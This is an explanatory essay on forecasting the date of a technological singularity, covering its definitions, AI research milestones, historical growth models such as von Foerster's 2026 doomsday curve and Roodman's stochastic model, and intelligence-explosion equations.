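# Forecasting when a technological singularity will arrive, and how the date changes the value of acting now

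## What a technological singularity is and why its date matters

A technological singularity is a hypothesised transition in which technological progress becomes too fast for people to predict or steer. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) drives this progress by doing the research needed to build better AI. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function goes to infinity or otherwise stops being well-behaved. People have applied it to technology since at least the 1950s. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever faster technical change. Ulam wrote that this change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

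The word has since gained many meanings. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature and sorted the main ones into three groups: an intelligence explosion, a limit of prediction, and accelerating change. Writers often mix them, but we need to separate them here because someone who gives a date for "the singularity" may mean any of them.

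### Explosion, horizon and acceleration

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.

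Good's argument shows why each generation of machines might be better than the last, but not how long each generation takes. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, each generation takes longer than the one before and the explosion dies out. Much of the later modelling work is about whether this happens.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence but emphasized our inability to foresee what follows. He described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals can adapt to problems, he argued, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments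 much faster still would differ from us roughly as we differ from other animals, so we should expect to predict their actions about as well as animals predict ours.

Vinge saw four possible routes to such minds: a single computer, a large network that "wakes up", a very close link between person and machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed, which is perhaps what von Neumann had in mind.

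The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of accelerating change. Under his "law of accelerating returns," as Sandberg summarizes it, an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to make the next ones, so its progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the exponential growth rate itself rises. Any one technique, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, and another takes over. Kurzweil applies this to biological evolution as well as to technology. He also expects people to merge with their machines, so that the greater intelligence that results is partly human.

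Kurzweil and Vinge are less compatible than their shared vocabulary suggests. Kurzweil extends a curve past the date of the singularity to predict what follows, but Vinge's point is that nobody should trust the curve there. An exponential curve also has no special point, because each doubling looks like the one before, so a forecaster has to choose a level on the curve to get a date from it.

Some growth equations have a finite-time singularity, which means their solution reaches infinity on a definite date. Sandberg complains that critics have dismissed the whole subject because nothing physical becomes infinite, even though hardly anyone in the field believes in infinite progress. Such an equation is best read as a sign that the model must fail before that date.

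### Choosing something to date

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity. It is hard to say what observation would prove him right or wrong. A singularity defined as a limit of prediction is no easier to check, since the limit depends on who is predicting. Vinge instead gave dates for greater-than-human intelligence, saying he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

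Forecasters now do the same thing more deliberately by choosing a milestone, a concretely defined event that stands in for the singularity, and forecasting when it will happen. Several current milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

The nearest of these is the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a more precise definition, which the same forecasters needed for their computer model. A system is an AC if it could replace all the human programmers on a present-day AI project, using 5% of the project's computing power, and the work would go as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI.

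A system could pass that test and still be unable to tell which experiments are worth running. The forecasters call this skill research taste, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has this skill. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human team without AI. SAR is the milestone closest to Good's idea, because from then on AI can do all the research that improves AI.

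Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is broader. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only AI research. A system passes the 2025 model's test if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It need not automate them all at once, since there may not be enough chips. The modellers warn that their step from skill at AI research to general skill is very rough.

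Academic surveys have tended to use high-level machine intelligence as the milestone instead, meaning unaided machines that outperform people at every task, including the physical work that TED-AI leaves out. Economists look at a further consequence, explosive economic growth. A common threshold is 30% annual growth in world output, which would double output in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at a more familiar 3%. Reaching that rate would take factories, power stations and robots as well as software, so it could happen well after TED-AI.

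None of these milestones is ideal. Statisticians measure and publish world output, but the important decisions may have been made long before it grows at 30% a year. AC comes early enough to serve as a warning, but it depends on what a company would choose if forced, and outsiders may not be able to tell when it has been reached.

### How people who agree can give different dates

Suppose two forecasters both expect AC in 2029, SAR in 2030, TED-AI in 2032 and explosive growth in 2037. One defines the singularity as Good did and dates it to 2030. The other defines it as an economic event and dates it to 2037. Their dates differ by seven years only because their definitions differ.

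The effect also appears in real forecasts, sometimes on a much larger scale. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures forecasters cite, produced median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. Because occupations consist of tasks, a machine that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job. It is hard to believe that 69 years of development separate the two, and the wording of the questions is a better explanation for most of the gap.

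Forecasters can also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, put the median date for AC at mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland put it at mid-2030. They disagree about what will happen, partly because they put different numbers into the same model.

A forecast date depends as much on the conditions it assumes as on the milestone it refers to. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures forecasters admitted that they had never been clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Since August 2026 they have assumed for their dates that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects a long pause could therefore accept all their figures and still give a much later date.

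The newest and most alarming forecasts concern different events. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, in both cases assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed modestly, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% on the same evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the consensus even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI is that those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. That is compatible with the SAR forecasts, because a company could have its automated researcher in 2027 and the catastrophe could follow years later, or never.

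Mowshowitz lists several other events that people may be counting down to, including the first large effects on the physical world, the moment when humans are no longer needed in AI research, and a visible takeover by AI. He also lists a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. This point is nearly impossible to observe, but for some purposes its date matters most.

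### Reading the numbers in a forecast

A careful forecast is a probability distribution over the arrival date, which is when the chosen milestone is reached. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival. The survival probability for a given date is the chance that the milestone has not been reached by then. The hazard rate is the chance that it will be reached in the next year, given that it has not been reached yet.

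If the hazard rate is a constant 7% a year, the chance that the singularity has not arrived after one year is 93%, and after two years it is 93% of 93%. With a constant hazard rate $h$, the survival probability after $t$ years is $S(t) = (1-h)^t$.

| Years from now | Not yet arrived | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | 48% | 52% |
| 20 | 23% | 77% |
| 30 | 11% | 89% |

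So a hazard of 7% a year gives about even odds of arrival within ten years (the median is 9.6 years). The chance is less than 70%, the sum of ten sevens, because each year's 7% applies only if the singularity hasn't already arrived. For the same reason, the chance of arrival in the tenth year, as seen from today, is only 3.6%, which is 7% of the 52% chance of reaching the start of that year without arrival.

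If the hazard is constant, the median also stays the same number of years away. Someone who holds this forecast and sees no singularity after ten years will then put the median another 9.6 years off. A receding median is therefore not by itself evidence of a mistake, although forecasters who can't admit a mistake sometimes push their dates back too.

Hazard rates need not be constant, and two forecasts with nearly the same median can differ widely in the near term. A hazard of 2% a year for five years, followed by 11.8% a year for the next five, also gives a 52% chance within ten years. But it gives only a 10% chance within the first five, compared with 30% under the constant hazard. Anyone planning for the next five years needs to know which hazard pattern applies.

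The late end of a forecast can tell us just as little about its median. At the end of 2025, Lifland's median for AC was the middle of 2032, his 10th percentile was 2027, and his 90th was 2085. Some forecasts also give some probability to "never". Vinge described how that might happen. Hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work it needs, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never become superhumanly intelligent.

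The doubling time describes how fast a quantity grows and does not directly measure how likely an event is. A quantity with doubling time $d$ grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ over a period $t$. Among such quantities, forecasters have relied most on the time horizon, which the research group METR measures. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated reliability.

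A small change in the doubling time can shift a forecast date by more than a year. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, from 5.5 months to 4. Going from one-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, takes eleven doublings. That is about five years at 5.5 months per doubling, and three years and eight months at 4. The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, which forecasters who expect runaway progress doubt.

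### What the date does to present choices

The date bears on what is worth doing now in two ways.

A singularity can end the ordinary consequences of an action or make them insignificant. A programme that starts to produce benefits in 2050 will do the good expected of it only if the world it was designed for still exists. An invention that takes thirty years to perfect may matter little if machines could produce it in an afternoon after fifteen.

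The arrival of a singularity can also fix some consequences in place for a very long time. If the values, institutions or balance of power at the time of the transition persist, so do the effects of whatever shaped them. Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable if it was possible at all, but he also wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to setting off an avalanche, where a small push can have large effects and it may not be clear which way to push.

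## Extrapolating the long-run growth of population and output

The oldest way of dating the singularity uses estimates of population or economic output over many centuries, rather than data about computers. A forecaster fits a curve to these estimates and finds the date at which the curve goes vertical.

Not every growth curve becomes infinite on a particular date. In exponential growth, the growth rate $r$ stays the same however large the population $N$ becomes, so $dN/dt = rN$. The solution, $N = N_0e^{rt}$, doubles in a fixed time and eventually passes any level, but it is finite on every date.

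Now suppose that the growth rate is itself proportional to $N$, perhaps because twice as many people have twice as many ideas to share. Then $dN/dt = aN^2$. Under this equation $1/N$ falls by the same amount, $a$, every year. Something that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date, and when $1/N$ reaches zero, $N$ is infinite. If we call that date $t^*$ and write $K$ for $1/a$, the solution is

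$$N = \frac{K}{t^* - t}$$

If $K$ is 200 billion, the population is 1 billion with 200 years to go, 2 billion with 100, 4 billion with 50 and 8 billion with 25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into the 200 years. This hyperbolic growth has a finite-time singularity, as does any equation of the form $dN/dt = aN^{1+B}$ with $B$ above zero.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

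In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted such a curve to world population. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can talk to each other, and the three argued that a larger human population might therefore cope better with nature and grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and their least-squares fit gave

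$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The exponent of 0.99 almost exactly matches the $N^2$ law. The date, 2026.87, is Friday, 13 November 2026. Their margin of error was 5.5 years either way, too wide to single out a day, and David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks they chose the date tongue in cheek. They took the regularity behind it more seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population evidence of his day, and Napoleon to within 30.

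The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The prediction held up well for more than thirty years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway to the date. But by then the growth rate was already below the one the formula implies. That rate is $0.99/(2026.87-t)$ a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. From about 1980, the formula implied faster growth than humanity has ever had, but total population took more than a decade longer to fall below the predicted level.

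*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted in October 2026 that the predicted date was a month away and the population was still finite. The date has now passed, and the population is still finite. The prediction's margin of error runs to 2032, but by 2020 the world's population was already less than a third of the predicted number.

The feedback behind the curve has three links: more people have more ideas, better ideas yield more food and goods, and more food and goods support more children. The last link broke, in that output kept growing but no longer increased the population at the old rate. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) reports that world fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. One explanation, which he takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better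 technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

### Kremer, Hanson, and Johansen and Sornette

Von Foerster's team gave a loose argument for their curve, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer derived the same equation from an economic model. In the version Sandberg sets out, output is $Y = Y_0(AL)^{1-\alpha}$, where $A$ is technology, $L$ is population and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Each extra person adds less output than the last unless technology improves. Population rises until output per person falls to subsistence, and technology grows at a rate proportional to population, $A'/A = cL$.

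The $N^2$ law follows in two steps. Output per person can stay at subsistence only if $L^{\alpha}$ grows in proportion to $A^{1-\alpha}$, so the growth rate of population is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the growth rate of technology. Since technology grows at the rate $cL$, we get

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{c(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}L^2$$

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that a larger population at one date went with faster growth up to the next. For the data up to 1960, he estimated $B$, the extra exponent in $N^{1+B}$, at 1.22, a little above the 1.0 of the pure $N^2$ law. His contribution was a mechanism for a world in which people have more children when their incomes rise, which stopped being the case around 1960, when the series ends.

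Robin Hanson, another economist, used output instead. In 2000 he modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, over two million years as a sum of exponentials, $Y = \sum_i c_i\,2^{t/d_i}$, where term $i$ has starting size $c_i$ and doubling time $d_i$. A fast-growing term can start so small that it is negligible for a million years, and then overtake the rest. Hanson's terms correspond roughly to toolmaking, farming and industry. Their doubling times get shorter and shorter, and he extrapolated this pattern to project a further term. According to Roodman, its doubling time would be measured in days.

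The sum never reaches infinity, but it does imply that a new mode could arrive with little notice. A sector that makes up 1% of an otherwise roughly static economy needs about 6.6 doublings to make up half. That takes about a century if it doubles every 15 years, and less than seven months if it doubles every month. The weakness is that Hanson had only a handful of past modes from which to infer the next.

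Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette returned to the hyperbola in 2001 and fitted it to very long series, including the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output over a million years. They wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", much as water changes abruptly at its boiling point. On this reading, the fall in fertility doesn't undermine the forecast, because it may be the start of the new regime. But a boom, a collapse and a gentle levelling-off are all changes of regime, so it is hard to think of an outcome that would count against the forecast.

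### Roodman's stochastic model

All these curves are smooth, and history isn't. A plague or the fall of an empire affects everything that comes after it, so the deviations from a fitted curve are not independent errors that average out. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model in which chance enters at every moment. Informally,

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = sY^B + \delta + \text{random shock}$$

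where $Y$ is gross world product, the first term is growth from reinvested output and $\delta$ is usually a small loss through depreciation. His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts output at \$1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence \$400 each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was \$73.6 trillion.

The fit gives $B = 0.55$, so each doubling of the economy raises the first term by 46%. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in $10^{69}$, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion merely possible. That figure allows for chance within the model but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Tom Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model also gives a 50% chance of growth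 of at least 30% a year by 2043, four years before the median explosion date.

The model's best feature is that it can be checked against history. For each date, Roodman refitted it using only earlier data and simulated what should come next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly, without long runs of high or low values. These runs show that the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model allows and that recent growth has been slower and steadier.

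A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that periods with or without acceleration tend to persist, a pattern that Roodman's model ignores for simplicity. The world has had about 40 years of relative stagnation, and the commenter guessed that accounting for this would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. That would put the median date between 2067 and 2087, or later.

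### Nordhaus's tests

If an economic singularity were close, the economy should already show signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus worked out what those signs would be and looked for them in American data.

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" (roughly, computers and software), and the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. If it is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production. Because the economy produces that capital itself, growth then accelerates without limit, even if technology improves at a constant rate. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving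 by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

He then applied six tests for a singularity, counting growth of 20% a year as one. Four gave no support for it. The elasticity was too close to 1 to tell whether it was above or below. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and was down to 1.0% a year in 2000–14. The stock of capital was not rising relative to output, and he found no sign that bad statistics were hiding a boom.

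The other two tests were weakly positive. Capital's share of income was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and information capital was becoming a larger part of total capital. But the simulated economy reaches 20% growth only when capital's share passes 80%, which would happen in about 2100 at the observed pace. The trend in information capital implies a wait of more than a century. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

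These tests are more informative than a curve fitted to ancient populations because each concerns a step in the mechanism, but they still rely on extrapolation. In Nordhaus's own model, capital's share rises faster as growth picks up, so if the model is right, a straight line through recent values probably gives too late a date. His data also end around 2015, before firms had built or bought any of today's AI systems. And the elasticity may matter less than he thought. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which output becomes infinite in finite time because data and capital make each other more productive, without assuming that capital easily replaces labour. The result is theoretical and gives no date, but it means that an elasticity of 1 or below would not rule out a singularity.

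### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil forecasts human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 by extrapolating a much shorter series, the price and speed of computing. His law of accelerating returns implies that the trend should outlast any one technique. Nordhaus confirmed the trend, finding that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, or by half about every eleven months.

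Forecasters usually pick an estimate of the brain's computing capacity as the level to reach on this curve. Nordhaus cites $10^{18}$ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 ran at $93\times10^{15}$, and speeds had been growing by 82% a year. At that rate, supercomputers would close the 10.8-fold gap in four years and match the brain in 2020. (Nordhaus wrote that this would happen in 2017, but his figures give 2020.) A supercomputer did pass $10^{18}$ in 2022, but it was not a mind.

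The main weakness here is the step from computing power to intelligence, which the trend in hardware cannot justify. The estimate of the brain's capacity matters less, because even if it were ten times too low, the date would move by less than four years. Kurzweil's date of 2029 now falls among the dates that AI forecasters give for their own milestones. That is to his credit, but those forecasters rely on what AI systems can do, which is only partly due to hardware prices. His date of 2045 depends on the level he chose.

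### How much the data and the curve matter

An obvious objection to the historical method is that nobody knows how many people lived in 5000 BCE or how much they produced. Roodman tested how much this matters by changing his data and rerunning the model.

| Data used | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| Older output figures scaled down, the earliest by 63% | 2050 |
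| Older output figures scaled up, the earliest to 2.7 times | 2043 |
| Series extended back to 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| Same extension, with annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's output estimates, stopped in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population instead of output | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient figures move the projected date of the explosion by only three or four years. Recent data matter far more. The median date is 2031 if the series stops in 2000 and 2047 if it continues to 2019. Using population, which reflects the fall in fertility, delays the explosion by more than a century. Using output per person gives a nonsensical result, because the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

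The choice of curve matters even more, because it determines whether the model predicts a singularity date at all. Sandberg gives the simplest case, in which knowledge $X$ grows as $X' = gX^{\varphi}$. If $\varphi$ is 1, growth is exponential, but if it is even slightly above 1, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. Estimates of ancient populations cannot distinguish between exponents that close. Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Kremer adapted, has the same feedback loop between population and technology but a slightly different equation, and its output accelerates forever without becoming infinite. Someone who fits a hyperbola therefore assumes that an explosion date exists and uses the data only to estimate when it is.

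The standard view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century. But Roodman points out that economists usually get steady growth from their models only by assuming that some input grows steadily. If output feeds back into every input, growth tends to speed up or collapse. The last two centuries support the assumption of steady growth, at least in the richest countries, but economists cannot explain steady growth as simply as they can explain accelerating growth.

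### Whether AI could restart the feedback

The fall in fertility broke the link from output to people. But the loop only needs something that can produce ideas. If AI systems can do research, output can buy more of them in the form of chips and electricity, and their supply would not be limited by the fall in fertility that comes with rising incomes.

Models of growth can represent this by including capital, as well as people, as an input to research. Sandberg describes one with a fixed population, in which technology improves at a rate proportional to $K^{\beta}A^{\theta}$, where $K$ is capital and $A$ is the level of technology. Capital in this model tends to grow in proportion to technology over the long run, so when $A$ doubles, $K$ also doubles and the rate of improvement is multiplied by $2^{\beta+\theta}$. If $\beta + \theta$ is greater than 1, the rate more than doubles each time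 technology doubles, and the model has a finite-time singularity even without population growth.

Roodman's analysis suggests that the usual objection, that ideas get harder to find, is not enough by itself. In his example, output feeds back into technology, capital, population and skills, and a parameter measures how past discoveries affect the productivity of further research. Zero means no effect, and negative numbers mean that research gets harder. Output cannot settle at a constant level as long as the parameter is above −9, and American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest it is about −3. The crucial condition is therefore that more output can be used to increase every important input. At present, it cannot increase the number of researchers at anything like the rate the feedback loop would need, but capable AI would change that.

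Limits on physical inputs are harder to overcome. When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy grew rapidly, exhausted the resources and fell to zero. He does not think this is likely, since people would respond to the shortage, but it shows that the same feedback can end in collapse. Researchers remain divided on whether AI will cause explosive growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of twelve arguments for and against it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even for this century and stressed how uncertain that estimate was.

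History therefore gives some support to the claim that growth tends to accelerate when output can produce more of whatever has the ideas. Roodman's 2047 date comes from a model in which this feedback has run without a break since 10,000 BCE, but the evidence since 1960 is that it weakened. If AI restarts it, the date will depend on when machines can do a researcher's work, and historical data on population and output are almost no help in predicting that. Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth has already returned as a hypothesis about software, where the growing quantity is the capability of AI systems.

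## Modelling AI that improves AI

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if machines took over the research that makes computers faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives Solomonoff's argument with round numbers. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total, after which computing speed is infinite.

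The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time needed for all the generations of machines can be finite even if their speeds don't grow exponentially. The total is finite, for example, if the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times as fast, but not if they are only 10 and 100 times as fast.

Solomonoff's sum assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the pace of doubling in chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Recent models of an intelligence explosion allow for this increase.

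### The research equation

Several of these models start from an equation that another economist, Charles Jones, published in 1995 to describe research by people:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ gives the returns to effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if $\lambda$ is 1, but less than doubles it if $\lambda$ is below 1, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate of $\delta L^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$, so with $\beta$ at 1 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate.

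For AI, let $A$ be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. Once AI does all the research, the labour supply is $L = CA$, where $C$ is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Substituting this for $L$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Tom Davidson and his colleagues used this substitution in a 2026 paper, and Ord traces it to Solomonoff and Moravec. Modellers often hold $C$ constant because they expect software to improve much faster than companies can add chips and data centres. Davidson calls the runaway case a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new hardware.

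Each doubling of $A$ now has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the effective research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, and it makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is larger, so a positive feedback loop is not enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* examines what else is needed, which in this model is a returns ratio, $\lambda/\beta$, above 1.

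The table shows ten doublings of software efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, for three returns ratios. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in each case.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Returns ratio | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 15.7 months | 7.6 years |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 12 days | 1.5 years |

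If the ratio is below 1, growth slows but never stops. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the equation has a finite-time singularity.

Ord uses $r$ for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$, while other authors use it for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. The two are easy to confuse because one is above 1 exactly when the other is. In the last row of the table they are almost equal, at 1.39 and 1.386, but only because $\beta$ is close to 1.

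### A worked example

The last row uses the central values in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper has 22 authors, including Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Li and colleagues illustrate their results with the same values.

Write $\varepsilon$ for $\lambda - \beta$, which is 0.39. In von Foerster's population equation, $1/N$ fell in a straight line until it reached zero. Here $A^{-0.39}$ does the same. If the growth rate at the start is $g$, it reaches zero after

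$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g}$$

A quantity that doubles every 4.5 months grows at a rate of $\ln 2/4.5 = 0.154$ a month, so $t^*$ is $1/(0.39\times0.154)$, or about 16.7 months.

In this calculation, a doubling would take 4.5 months if growth stayed at its initial rate. Because growth speeds up, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If we instead set the first doubling at 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, and the equation diverges after 19.0 months. Chan and colleagues summed the first nine doublings, which take about seventeen months and leave software progress about eleven times as fast as at the start. At ten times the original speed, a year's progress takes about five weeks.

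The 16.7 and 19.0 months are both counted from when AI can do all of AI research, which is roughly the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. The equation doesn't predict when that will happen, so neither figure is a forecast of when the singularity will arrive. If it happened at the start of 2029, progress would be about ten times faster by mid-2030. The equation would diverge within a few months of that, but only by fitting infinitely many doublings into the last few weeks. Chan and colleagues note that physical limits must eventually push the returns ratio below 1.

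### Where the values come from

Researchers usually estimate the returns ratio by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In Jones's equation, $A$ can grow at a steady rate only if $L^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ grow at the same rate, which makes the growth rate of $A$ divided by the growth rate of $L$ equal to $\lambda/\beta$. If research effort grew by 20% a year and software efficiency by 28%, the ratio would be about 1.4.

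*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies Jones's model to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In each field, much of the probability lay above 1, but the wide uncertainty also included values below 1. Chan and colleagues build on this work. According to Dong Jing (2026), reporting for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, their paper cites central estimates of between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. One estimate they quote has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09.

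The underlying data are poor. Nobody has a good measure of research effort, so Ho and Whitfill had to rely on substitutes such as the number of published papers. These counts miss ideas that language-model researchers took from other fields and that companies took from universities. AI companies have also had far more computing power for experiments each year, and if that produced some of the progress, an estimate that credits everything to researchers is too high. Ho and Whitfill concluded that targeted experiments would do more to settle the matter than further work on the historical data.

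The value of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is surprising because it implies that doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord gives Jones's model with $\lambda$ no higher than 1. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 and leaving $\beta$ at 1.01 would bring the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ just below 1 and rule out an explosion. But if the historical estimate of the ratio is right, a lower $\lambda$ requires a lower $\beta$, so changing only one of them would be inconsistent.

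If we halve $\lambda$ and $\beta$, to 0.70 and 0.505, their ratio is still 1.386, but their difference, $\varepsilon$, falls to 0.195 and the time to divergence doubles to 33 months. The ratio determines whether there is an explosion, and the difference determines how long it takes. We can estimate only the ratio from data on a period of steady growth, so even a perfect estimate would leave the timing unknown.

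### Growth without a vertical asymptote

Under the power-law equation, either the growth rate never rises or $A$ reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that feedback can also produce something in between. If $dA/dt = A\log A$, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but $A$ is finite on every date. $A$ might go from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million in equal periods, and keep squaring itself forever. This equation could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose. Kurzweil preferred it to the power law because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

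For any equation $dA/dt = f(A)$ in which $f$ stays positive, the time to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small gain:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

The solution has a vertical asymptote only if this integral is finite. Intermediate cases are rare among smooth equations, but they become typical once the model includes feedback delays.

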